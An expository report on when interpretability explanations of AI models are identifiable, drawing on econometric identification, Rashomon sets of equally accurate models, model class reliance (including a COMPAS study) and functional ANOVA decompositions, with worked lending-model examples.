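# When interpretability explanations are identifiable, and what follows when they are not

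## What does it mean for an explanation of a model to be identifiable?

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that an automatic training procedure has set. Anyone who has the weights can replay every step of the arithmetic, but they still lack a description short enough to use. An interpretability explanation provides one by dividing the model's behaviour into parts that people can understand. Some explanations divide a prediction among the input variables, such as income and debt. Others identify a small group of internal components that carries out a task, match the network to an algorithm that a person could write down, or break its internal activity into patterns that each represent something.

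An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one, among incompatible explanations, that fits the available evidence and meets the stated criteria. Suppose a bank has two equally accurate explanations of its lending model, one in which decisions depend on income and another in which they depend on postcode. Accuracy is then no reason to prefer either explanation. The term comes from econometrics, the statistics of economic data, where several confusions about explanations of AI models already occur in a simpler form.

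### Supply, demand and a prankster

Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the concept, credits Philip Wright with the first sighting of the textbook case. In 1915 Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upwards, was really a supply curve. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, gave the property its name and worked the case through. Let q be the quantity of a good sold and p its price:

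demand: q + αp + ε = u
supply: q + γp + η = v

Here α and γ are the slopes an economist wants to know, ε and η are constants, and u and v are random shifts that nobody observes. Each observation is a price and a quantity at which both equations hold. Now a prankster who knows the true numbers takes two thirds of the demand equation, adds one third of the supply equation, and announces the result as demand:

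q + ((2α + γ)/3)p + (2ε + η)/3 = (2u + v)/3

The forgery has the form of a demand equation, and every observation that satisfies the true pair satisfies it too. If the prankster keeps the signs of the slopes plausible, the economist cannot detect the forgery from any number of observations without a further assumption about the shifts, such as that u and v are independent.

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) turned such examples into definitions in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. A *structure* is a complete account of how the data arise. It consists of specific equations with the numbers filled in and a specific probability distribution for the unobserved quantities. Each structure generates exactly one distribution of observable data, but many structures can generate the same distribution. Structures that do so are *observationally equivalent*. Koopmans and Reiersol called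 the set of structures under consideration a "model", but this report calls it the "permitted class" because "model" here means a trained AI system. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every permitted structure that is observationally equivalent to the true one.

That definition applies to single quantities, so parts of an explanation can be identifiable when the whole is not. In another of Koopmans's markets, demand depends on this year's income and last year's, and supply depends on neither. The price slope of demand is still not identifiable. But any mixture of the two equations scales both income effects by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, and the data determine the relative importance of past and present income.

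The *identified set* is the set of values compatible with the evidence. A quantity is *point identified* if this set has one member, and *partially identified* if it has more than one but still excludes some values. Lewbel gives the example of a survey that records only the share of each household's budget spent on food, which averages β. Because budget shares cannot be negative and must sum to one, the average share spent on clothing lies between 0 and 1 − β. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, complained that social scientists had long treated identification as a yes-or-no matter and so overlooked how useful such bounds can be.

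### Assumptions and conventions

Koopmans used rainfall to make the demand curve identifiable. Suppose that rainfall affects the supply of a crop but has no direct effect on demand. Mixing any of the supply equation into the demand equation then brings in rainfall, which the economist has ruled out of demand. Demand becomes identifiable, though supply does not. The exclusion of rainfall from demand is an *identifying assumption*, a substantive and possibly false claim that removes rivals from the permitted class. It works only if rainfall does affect supply, because otherwise the mixed equations contain no rainfall and are still permitted.

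Koopmans and Reiersol observed that when assumptions are only just sufficient to identify an equation, the data cannot test them. An economist who wants an answer can therefore choose assumptions that produce one. Koopmans and Reiersol insisted that the assumptions should rest on prior knowledge, and possibly on simplicity, but never on "the desire for identifiability".

A *normalisation* can look just like an identifying assumption, but it doesn't change what the evidence can determine. Gao (2026) proves this in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, defining a normalisation as the choice of one representative from each class of equivalent accounts. Gao compares this to temperature. A warming from 1°C to 11°C is a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin. The warming is real, but the percentage depends on where the scale puts its zero.

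Factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain test scores as weighted sums of a few hidden abilities, needs both devices. A normalisation fixes the units and order of the abilities, but there are still infinitely many ways to remix them into new ones that fit the scores equally well. To choose among these, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone assumed that each ability has no effect on some minimum number of the tests. Koopmans and Reiersol had to strengthen this assumption before it was of practical use. The assumption is a claim about minds and tests, so data can provide evidence against it. Researchers looking for meaningful patterns inside a neural network face much the same remixing problem.

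### Why more data may not help

Koopmans separated identification from estimation by supposing that the researcher knows the exact probability distribution behind the observations, as if the sample were infinite. Any uncertainty that would still remain is an identification problem, and the rest is an estimation problem. Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that collecting more observations of the same kind reduces estimation problems, but reducing identification problems requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

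Survey refusals create an identification problem that a larger sample doesn't solve. In the US Current Population Survey, more than 40% of income reports are missing (Dominitz and Manski, 2025, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*). A survey twice the size with the same refusal rate would have twice as many refusals and still no information about what the refusers earn. A different kind of data, such as tax records, might help. Assuming that people who refuse earn the same as otherwise similar people who answer would also help, but this popular assumption is often hard to defend. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

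### Two coefficients that cannot come apart

A small invented case brings all this closer to AI. Loan officers have set credit limits, y, by some rule that weighs two figures for monthly income, the applicant's own statement x₁ and the employer's x₂:

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

In every record on file the two figures are equal, and the limit is five times the income. Since x₂ always equals x₁, the equation reduces to y = (b₁ + b₂)x₁, and the observed slope shows only that b₁ + b₂ = 5. Weights of 4 and 1 produce exactly the same records as 0 and 5, or 12 and −7. Lewbel lists this situation, perfect collinearity, among the common reasons point identification fails. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *identification*, give the general rule that a function of the parameters is identifiable if all observationally equivalent structures give it the same value. By this rule, the sum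 b₁ + b₂ is identifiable, but b₁ and b₂ individually are not.

There is a mechanical test as well. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, showed that, under weak regularity conditions, parameters are locally identifiable (no equivalent rival lies close by) exactly when the information matrix has an inverse. This matrix measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. If the officers' decisions include some normally distributed noise, the matrix here is proportional to

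[ 1 1 ]
[ 1 1 ]

and its determinant is 1·1 − 1·1 = 0, so it has no inverse. The blind direction is the one that raises b₁ and lowers b₂ by the same amount.

A million more records of the same sort would determine the sum of 5 to many decimal places, but they would not narrow the range of possible values for b₁. Assumptions can narrow that range. If the officers never held a higher income against anyone, both weights are at least zero, so b₁ lies between 0 and 5. If they also trusted the applicant's figure at least as much as the employer's, b₁ lies between 2.5 and 5. If they weighed the two equally, it is 2.5. Each narrower answer depends on an assumption that these records cannot confirm. Setting b₂ to zero and writing b₁ = 5 is harmless as a convention for recording the sum, but it becomes an identifying assumption if someone then concludes that the officers ignored the employers' figures.

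We can train a model with the same two-term formula on the records using gradient descent, the standard procedure, which starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts each coefficient to reduce the error. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, both coefficients change by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays constant. Coefficients that start at 3 and 0 end at 4 and 1, while coefficients that both start at 0 both end at 2.5. The two trained models give every applicant on file the same limit.

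An analyst who has the first of these models can give it two figures that differ, which never happens in the old records. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 returns 4, and x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 returns 1. These two queries fully identify the model's coefficients. But the analyst learns nothing about the loan officers from them, because the split between 4 and 1 came from the starting values. To learn about the officers, the analyst would need to see the limit an officer set for an applicant whose two figures differed.

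### Watching and intervening

The records and the queries with mismatched figures are different kinds of evidence. *Observational* evidence comes from running a system on its usual inputs and recording what happens. *Interventional* evidence comes from setting some quantity by force and recording the result. Manski uses a mirror to illustrate the limits of observational evidence. Someone who only watches a person and their mirror image move together, however many times, cannot deduce whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or some common stimulus moves both. Manski resolves the question with outside knowledge of optics and human behaviour. An intervention, such as moving the mirror, would be another way to resolve it.

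Economists can rarely experiment on an economy, but researchers can intervene on a neural network as they please. They can change its inputs, or overwrite an activation (an intermediate number the network computes on the way to its output) and let the rest of the computation proceed. This is a large advantage over most sciences, and it makes the cases where explanations are still not unique more interesting.

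Those failures occur at two levels. Many models may fit the same dataset, as the 4-and-1 and 2.5-and-2.5 models both fit the lending records. Statisticians call a set of such nearly equally accurate models a Rashomon set. Many explanations may also fit the same model. Resolving the ambiguity at one level need not resolve it at the other. The mismatched queries established what the first trained model does with its inputs but gave no further evidence about the officers' rule.

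The second level exists even though the weights are open to inspection and any precise question about what the network would do under a given intervention has one answer. An explanation is shorter than the network, so it leaves things out, and incompatible explanations can agree on every case anyone checks. Suppose the analyst tests explanations of the 4-and-1 model only on applicants from the file, whose two figures always match. "The limit is five times the applicant's figure" and "the limit is five times the employer's figure" then both score perfectly. They contradict each other about any applicant whose figures differ, and both are wrong about that applicant.

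### A formal version

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the second level a definition close to the econometric one. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and used standard methods to find statistically significant responses in parts of its brain. Some interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

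The paper treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, whose job is to answer questions about it. Three choices make up what it calls an interpretability task:

- a distribution μ over queries, which may be observational ("what does the network output on typical inputs?") or interventional ("what would it output if this activation were zero?");
- a class 𝓔 of admissible explanations, such as all linear rules or all subgraphs of the network;
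- an error measure D, which scores the gap between the network's answer and the explanation's.

The expected error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[ D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ], with q drawn from μ.

The task is identifiable if exactly one member of 𝓔 minimises L, up to symmetries the researcher has accepted in advance. This allowance serves as a normalisation.

The lending model shows the definition at work. Let the network be 4x₁ + x₂, let 𝓔 contain every rule c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, and let D be the squared difference. If all the queries come from the file, where both figures equal some x, then

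L = (5 − c₁ − c₂)² · E[x²],

which is zero for every pair that sums to 5. This is the identified set of the officers' weights over again, except that the unknown is now the best explanation of a model that the analyst has in hand. Give any weight at all to the query x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, and L gains a term proportional to (4 − c₁)². The unique minimiser is then c₁ = 4, c₂ = 1. Nothing about the network has changed, so identifiability cannot be a property of the network alone. It belongs to the network and the task together.

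Many existing scores fit the scheme. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. Its accuracy corresponds to observational queries, a class of linear rules and a classification error. Faithfulness scores for circuits use subgraphs as the class, and their queries switch off everything outside the subgraph. The distinction between identification and estimation also applies, because a researcher tries only finitely many queries, each on finitely many inputs, and so approximates L.

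### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failures that critics often group together as "fragility". The table below gives the paper's definitions, and the last column applies them to the loan records.

| Failure | What goes wrong | In the lending example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimation error | The explanation changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings | Two small batches of noisy records give slopes of 4.7 and 5.2 |
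| Misspecification | Even the best admissible explanation fits badly | Limits level off at high incomes, so no linear rule matches them |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Weights of 4 and 1 match the records as well as 0 and 5 |
| Mismatch of quantity and claim | The researcher measures one thing and reports another | An analyst reads 4 off the trained model and presents it as the officers' weight |

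Ordinary statistical care deals with the first. The residual risk, which is the lowest error that any member of the class achieves, exposes the second. For much of the fourth, the paper recommends a comparison with networks known to contain no relevant mechanism, and it reports one such test on BERT, an older language model. The test used probes to classify 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer. But the same probes also did well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and their performance on the trained network was not statistically distinguishable from this at any layer. Sentiment could therefore be read from the activations, but the probes' success was no evidence that training had produced a mechanism for computing it.

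Such a comparison discards explanations that would turn up in any network, trained or not, but it cannot fix non-identifiability, because two contradictory explanations of the same trained network may both survive it. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest of the four and holds that the most common interpretability tasks suffer from it. It supports this with a survey of failures reported elsewhere and one small example with a proof. This evidence makes the claim plausible for the field as a whole but doesn't establish it for any particular method, and the paper leaves it to future research to determine which tasks are identifiable.

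It distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. *Underspecification* means that there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, and it mainly affects methods that predict or correlate, such as probes and attributions. *Overdetermination* means that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour, as when two components both copy the input and either would do alone. This mainly affects causal methods. A researcher who removes a component and sees no change may have removed something important, because another component took over its role. In such a case, the effect of the removal is identified, but the claim that the mechanism is in this component and nowhere else is not.

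The recommended remedy is therefore a narrower class of explanations for underspecification and richer queries for overdetermination. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the distinction is not sharp. The two five-times rules for the lending model are a case of underspecification, since the analyst checked them only on observed inputs, yet a single extra query ruled out both.

### When the remedies are safe

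In what the paper calls the realizable case, some explanation in the class answers every query exactly, and neither remedy can enlarge the set of best explanations. The best explanations are then those that make no errors. Adding a query can expose an error in one of them but cannot remove an error already found, so the set can only shrink or stay the same. Removing queries therefore cannot make an unidentifiable task identifiable. Narrowing the class also cannot add to the set, as long as the narrower class keeps at least one perfect explanation.

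Most explanations of large networks are approximations, however, and the guarantee does not hold for approximations. A regulator who wants the main reason for each decision, for example, might allow only explanations that mention a single input variable. For the other trained model, 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂, and the one query x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the unique best explanation is then "2.5 times the applicant's figure", which has no error. If we add the query x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 at equal weight, that rule has an average squared error of 3.125. "2.5 times the employer's figure" has the same error, and no allowed rule does better, so the extra query has turned a unique answer into a tie. Narrowing the class of explanations also made the answer non-unique, because the same two queries single out the true formula when both input variables are allowed.

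The tie is the more informative result because it shows that the class was too small for the model. But an analyst who prefers a clean answer could drop the second query, report the unique winner and correctly describe the task as identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework does not stop anyone from choosing a task that makes a favoured explanation win. It asks researchers to state the queries, the class and the error measure, so that readers can treat a restriction to a few candidates as an assumption rather than a finding. Koopmans and Reiersol set economists a stricter standard in 1950, asking them to choose their assumptions for reasons other than the answer those assumptions would give.

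## How much can equally accurate models differ in what they rely on?

The two trained lending models gave every applicant on file the same credit limit but weighed the two income figures differently. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Breiman argued that a class of models often contains many that have about the same minimum error but describe the data differently. Two statisticians might each fit a model that passes the standard checks, yet reach different conclusions about how nature works. Breiman was criticising colleagues who fitted one simple model and read the causes of an outcome from its coefficients.

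### The set of good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into something an analyst can measure. Take a class F of permitted models, a loss L (the average error of a model's predictions) and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose loss is within ε of the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

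Here f* is the model in the class with the lowest loss over the whole population. Nobody knows which model that is, because analysts see only a sample. Fisher and colleagues therefore let the analyst choose a reference model in advance, such as a rule that a hospital already uses. For the same tolerance, the set defined by any reference model from the class contains the set defined by f*.

Raising the tolerance can only add models, and it can add them very quickly. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) calculates how many models qualify when decisions are yes-or-no, counting two models as different if they disagree on at least one of N records. For large N, the number approaches Bᴺ, where B rises with the tolerance and reaches 2 when every possible pattern of decisions qualifies. If B is only 1.1, a thousand records allow more than 10⁴¹ patterns, though this is a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰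 possible patterns.

The set of qualifying models also depends on the model class. If the reference model stays fixed, a more flexible class can enlarge the set but not shrink it. If the reference is the best model in the class, a more flexible class may contain a better one, and some models that used to qualify would no longer qualify. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) adds that the set depends on the loss function and the dataset, which the usual notation leaves out.

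Finding every member of the set is hard. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) described exact computation as intractable except for linear models with squared error. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) reports that researchers have since enumerated or represented the whole set for sparse decision trees, which ask a short series of questions, and for additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input variable. For neural networks, they can only train many models and keep the good ones. A range computed from such a sample can be narrower than the true range but not wider, because training may never reach the models at the ends of the true range.

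### Measuring reliance

Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how much a good model could depend on a particular input variable, x₁. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the model's loss on the data as they are.
2. Give each record the value of x₁ from some other record, leaving the outcome and the other inputs alone, and compute the loss again, averaged over all such swaps. The values of x₁ are still typical ones, but they no longer carry any information about the outcome.
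3. Compare the two losses, as a ratio or as a difference. This is the model's *reliance* on x₁. A ratio of 1, or a difference of 0, means no reliance.
4. Find the smallest and largest reliance of any model in the Rashomon set. This interval is called *model class reliance*.

If the top of the interval is low, no good model in the class depends much on x₁, and an analyst can discard it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model depends heavily on x₁. The interval is the same whichever training algorithm the analyst uses, provided the algorithm picks a model from the class.

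A common alternative is to delete x₁, train a new model and measure how much accuracy drops. This tests whether x₁ is dispensable, but not whether a given model uses it, because the new model can compensate by relying on other inputs.

The fourth step is an optimisation problem. Fisher and colleagues solve it efficiently for linear models with squared error, and with more work for a flexible class of kernel models, which base each prediction on an input's similarity to stored examples. They leave it open for neural networks.

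### Two correlated inputs

Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where x₁, x₂ and the noise all have mean 0 and variance 1, the noise is independent of both inputs, and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.95. The best model is x₁ + x₂, and its expected squared error is the variance of the noise, 1.0. The model 2x₁, which ignores x₂, has an error of x₂ − x₁ + noise. Since x₂ − x₁ has variance 1 + 1 − 2(0.95) = 0.1, the expected squared error of 2x₁ is 1.1. By symmetry, the expected squared error of 2x₂ is also 1.1.

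Fisher and colleagues derive a formula for the reliance of any linear model b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. In difference form it is

reliance on x₁ = 2b₁[Cov(y, x₁) − b₂Cov(x₁, x₂)] = 2b₁(1.95 − 0.95b₂),

which gives the following figures.

| Model | Loss | Loss after shuffling x₁ | Reliance on x₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2x₁ | 1.1 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| 2x₂ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

Two models that are each only 10% worse than the best can therefore differ so much that one relies entirely on x₁ and the other doesn't use it at all. If the class contains every linear model in x₁ and x₂, these two models also give the ends of the interval, to two decimal places, for a tolerance of 0.1. Smaller tolerances give narrower intervals.

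| Tolerance | Lowest reliance on x₁ | Highest reliance on x₁ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 3.42 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 5.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 7.80 |

The interval for x₂ is the same, but a good model cannot ignore both inputs, since a model that always predicts 0 has a loss of 4.9. The two intervals alone don't show this. *Variable Importance Clouds* records each model's reliance on all the inputs together, which shows the trade-off between x₁ and x₂.

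The figure of 7.8 also depends heavily on the shuffling. Pairing one record's x₁ with another's x₂ creates combinations, such as a very high x₁ with a very low x₂, that almost never occur in the data. Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version that swaps x₁ only between records with the same x₂. It measures how much a model uses information in x₁ that x₂ does not supply. In the example, conditional reliance is about 0.2 for the best model, 0.39 for 2x₁ and 0 for 2x₂, so most of the disagreement concerns information that the two inputs share. The conditional version is harder to estimate because exact matches are rare when the inputs are continuous or numerous.

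### An identified set with a chosen tolerance

Model class reliance reports the two ends of something very like an identified set. An amount of reliance belongs to the set if some model in the class has that reliance and fits the data well enough. (In a class with finitely many models, such as small decision trees, not every value in between need be attainable.)

The difference is the tolerance implied by "well enough". For an econometrician who knows the full distribution of the data, a structure either implies that distribution or it doesn't, which corresponds to a tolerance of zero. At zero tolerance, the example has a single answer, 2. The other intervals have width because the analyst accepts slightly worse models. If the correlation were exactly 1, as in the loan records, the ambiguity would remain even at zero tolerance. Every model with b₁ + b₂ = 2 would have a loss of 1.0, and reliance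 on x₁ would be 2b₁², which has no upper limit. Requiring both weights to be non-negative would restrict it to between 0 and 8. Once the analyst allows a small tolerance, a near-perfect correlation produces almost the same range as a perfect one.

An interval can still answer a useful question. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the tool, but they had its violent-crime scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They used kernel models to predict the score from five variables and set the tolerance at 10% of the loss. In ratio form, reliance on race and sex lay between 1.00 and 1.56, while reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony lay between 1.77 and 3.61. In this sample, every good model in the class therefore relied more on the second group of variables than on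 the first. Allowing for sampling error widened the intervals to 1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96, which overlap slightly.

To apply these bounds to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues had to make the identifying assumption that their class contained a good model that relied on each group of variables as much as COMPAS does, directly or through proxies. To test what happens when this assumption fails, they fitted straight-line models to simulated data with curved relationships. Their intervals remained reliable up to moderate curvature, where ordinary intervals based on one fitted model had begun to miss the true value. However, their intervals were two to four times as wide as the ordinary ones. With stronger curvature both kinds failed, mainly because no good straight-line model had the right reliance. Larger samples generally made the failures worse because they narrowed the intervals around a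 wrong answer.

### Averaging over resampled data

When a dataset is small, the Rashomon set can change drastically from one sample to the next. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) created 500 datasets by drawing records at random, with replacement, from a standard test problem with 124 records. The Rashomon set contained ten models for one dataset and more than ten thousand for another. For one input variable, the reliance interval ran from −0.1 to 0.33 in one dataset, so a good model could ignore the variable, and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, so every good model relied on it.

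Their remedy is to find the Rashomon set for every resampled dataset, measure the reliance of every model in each set, and average the results. For each input variable j and each value k, the *Rashomon importance distribution* is

RID_j(k) = average over resamples of (share of models in the set whose reliance on j is at most k).

Donnelly and colleagues estimate a distribution of reliance on each variable instead of an interval. On four simulated problems, they built ranges from a single dataset and compared them with the true reliance in 500 new datasets. Their ranges contained the true value about 95% of the time, while each competing method almost always missed it for at least one variable.

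Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV in infected cells. For one little-studied gene, LINC00486, the distribution gave a 78.4% probability of positive reliance. By contrast, the model class reliance interval included zero in 96.2% of resamples. The 78.4% figure implies that, averaged over resamples, about a fifth of the good models did not benefit from the gene. It is therefore often useful to good models but not necessary for them, although the researchers present their result as strong evidence that good models need it.

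The distribution is more informative than the interval because it weights the models, whereas an identified set leaves open how likely each possibility is. Donnelly and colleagues count every model in a set equally, or use volume in coefficient space when there are infinitely many. Writing the same models differently can change that volume, so the 78.4% describes a collection of decision trees and is not the probability that the gene affects HIV.

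Their proof that the method recovers the true importance also assumes that models with losses close to that of the true process have similar importance to it. They argue that this is realistic for linear and additive models. It fails when two inputs are perfectly collinear, because models with identical losses can then rely on the inputs differently. Resampling therefore helps with estimation error, but the proof assumes that the underlying identification problem does not arise.

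### Does accuracy require complexity?

Breiman saw a second difficulty, the Occam dilemma, in which people must choose between accuracy and understanding because accurate models have to be complicated. Rudin (2025) argues that the Rashomon effect removes this dilemma for a large group of problems. The argument starts with noisy outcomes, where the same inputs can lead to different results. Noise makes complex models perform worse on new data, which leads analysts to use simpler classes and leaves many models with about the same accuracy. When the set of good models is large, it is likely to contain a neighbourhood of similar functions. If simple functions can approximate complicated ones closely enough, at least one function in that neighbourhood is simple.

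Rudin supports this with Bruce Hoadley's reply to Breiman at the time. Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had found that his models with 27 to 36 input variables all performed equally well on test data. A readable scorecard did slightly better than a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman dismissed the case as an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. Rudin suggests that Breiman saw a trade-off because the simple models he used, plain linear models and decision trees grown by rules of thumb on 1980s computers, were too simple.

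The argument is convincing for noisy tabular data, such as data used to predict credit or medical risk. It is weaker where the inputs determine the answer, as in recognizing whether a photograph shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be smaller there. But *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that some image-recognition networks designed to be easier to interpret are as accurate as unrestricted ones, so large sets of good models exist in image recognition too.

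Rudin's conclusion is about which model to deploy. Users can see what a simple model relies on, but other good models, including other simple ones, may rely on something else. Rudin therefore recommends against using any single model to find out which variables matter in the world.

### Which kinds of randomness matter

Two training runs on the same data can produce different neural networks because training involves chance. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of this randomness: the starting weights, the order in which the network receives the data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They trained groups of 100 networks on three tabular datasets and two image datasets, varying one source at a time and then all three together. From each group, they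 kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best, using ten tolerances between 0.1 and 3 percentage points.

On the tabular data, varying the starting weights usually produced the smallest Rashomon sets, because accuracy varied more, yet the networks in these sets disagreed on more predictions. They also differed most in their attributions, even when Apicella and colleagues compared only networks that gave the same answer for the same input. Changing the data order or dropout gave larger sets of more similar networks, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much they differ.

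The differences between sources were smaller for images than for tables. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, at least two good networks disagreed on up to about half of the test images. An image counts as a disagreement even if only one network dissents, so the figure can be high even when most networks agree. The study used one type of network for tables and another for images, so its results don't show whether the data or the network explains the contrast.

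*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) compared two types of model on one task, identifying what caused a car's action in real driving scenes. It measured how closely good models of each type agreed when ranking their input variables by importance, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement averaged 0.32 among models built from decision trees and only 0.07 among graph neural networks. Spieker and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is inherent in the problem. At least some of the ambiguity must come from the models or from how the researchers prepared the data for them, since the two types agreed to such different degrees on the same scenes.

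### Is the tolerance arbitrary?

One objection to all these results is that an analyst can make the range wide or narrow by choosing the tolerance and the model class. In the correlated example, a tolerance of 0.1 allows a good model to ignore x₁, but a tolerance of 0.01 does not. The same tolerance can also admit very different shares of models from different classes. Spieker and colleagues kept every model with at least 95% of the best performance, which admitted all 100 of their tree models but only 32 of their 116 neural networks. They list this choice of threshold as a limitation of their study.

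One reply is to derive the tolerance from statistical theory. A profile likelihood interval, a standard kind of confidence interval, contains every value of a property for which some model gives the data nearly the maximum probability. Fisher and colleagues show that it has the same form as a range over a Rashomon set. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the 95% interval for a property of the true model corresponds to a tolerance of 3.84/(2n) for n records. In the correlated example, with normal noise of known variance, this becomes 3.84/n in squared error. If the covariances are known and the fitted model happens to match the true one, the interval for reliance on x₁ would run from about 1.3 to 2.8 with 1,000 records, and from about 1.9 to 2.1 with 100,000.

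This tolerance is not arbitrary, but it is meant for estimating what the best model might rely on, given a limited sample. The range shrinks to a point as data accumulate. For a bank that would accept any model within 1% of the best, the range does not shrink, because the bank would be just as willing to accept those models if the sample were larger. Such a user sets the tolerance by making a practical judgement about how much accuracy is worth giving up. *Interpretable Machine Learning* takes this view and advises making the tolerance as large as the application permits, to have more models to choose from.

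A third approach is to tune the tolerance on held-out data. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025), which uses disagreement among good models to decide which records to label next, found that the average accuracy of the models in the set peaked at a tolerance of 0.016 in one example. Tuning this way makes sense for prediction, but there is no particular reason to expect the tolerance with the best average accuracy to give the right range of explanations.

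The safest practice is to report the range at several tolerances, as Fisher and colleagues do for COMPAS. Sometimes the choice of tolerance doesn't matter. For example, agreement between attributions hardly changed across all ten tolerances for the image networks that Apicella and colleagues trained. When the choice does matter, readers can see how much accuracy someone must give up before a model without x₁ becomes acceptable.

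The choice of class is harder to defend in this way, because nobody can try every class. In the COMPAS study, the upper limit of 3.61 for reliance on age, prior offences and felony charges was the highest of any model in the class, accurate or not, so increasing the tolerance could not have raised it. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that COMPAS itself may rely on those variables more than any model in the class does.

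## Is there one correct way to divide a prediction among its inputs?

Researchers who could query COMPAS directly would not have to guess which class of models it belongs to. But they would still have to decide how to divide each score among the inputs, and even complete knowledge of the model doesn't settle that when inputs act together. For example, if a loan requires both a good income and low debt, there is no obvious way to split the approval between them.

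### Moving credit between effects

We can write any function of two inputs as a constant, a main effect of each input alone, and an interaction:

f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

With more inputs there is one term for every subset of them. The equation does not determine the terms, because adding any function of x₁ to f₁ and subtracting it from f₁₂ leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, the model f = x₁x₂, whose two inputs are each 0 or 1, returns 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Here are three of its decompositions.

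| Decomposition | Constant | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction only | 0 | 0 | 0 | x₁x₂ |
| Full effects minus an overlap | 0 | x₁ | x₂ | −1 if either input is 1, else 0 |
| Functional ANOVA | 1/4 | x₁/2 − 1/4 | x₂/2 − 1/4 | (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) |

Both rows describe the same function, but in the first neither input has an effect of its own, while in the second each input adds 1 by itself. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) call such accounts "contradictory" in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*.

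The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) restores uniqueness by putting as much as possible into the simpler terms. It requires a probability distribution w over the inputs. Each term f_u, which depends on a set u of inputs, must be orthogonal to every function g of only some of those inputs:

E_w[ f_u · g ] = 0

With two inputs, this means that each main effect averages to zero, and that the interaction averages to zero over either input when the other is fixed. The third row meets these conditions if the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At x₁ = 1, for example, the interaction is 1/4 half the time and −1/4 the other half. Giles Hooker extended the conditions to dependent inputs in 2007, although Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues still describe that case as hard to compute and to estimate from data. Uniqueness fails if the inputs always match, as in the loan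 records, because the effects of x₁ and x₂ are then indistinguishable under w.

For models built from decision trees, Lengerich and colleagues compute the decomposition by treating each interaction as a table. They subtract the average of each row and add it to the matching main effect, do the same for the columns, and repeat until every average is zero. In a model of Californian house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean before this procedure, but not after it.

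### One model, several populations

The answer depends on w even for a model as simple as x₁x₂. If the inputs are independent and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the constant is p², the main effects are p(x₁ − p) and p(x₂ − p), and the interaction is (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p). The interaction's share of the variance in the model's output is (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is 82% when p is 0.1, 33% when p is 0.5 and 5% when p is 0.9. Two banks running the same software on different applicants could therefore correctly report that the interaction explains most of the variation at one bank and almost none at the other.

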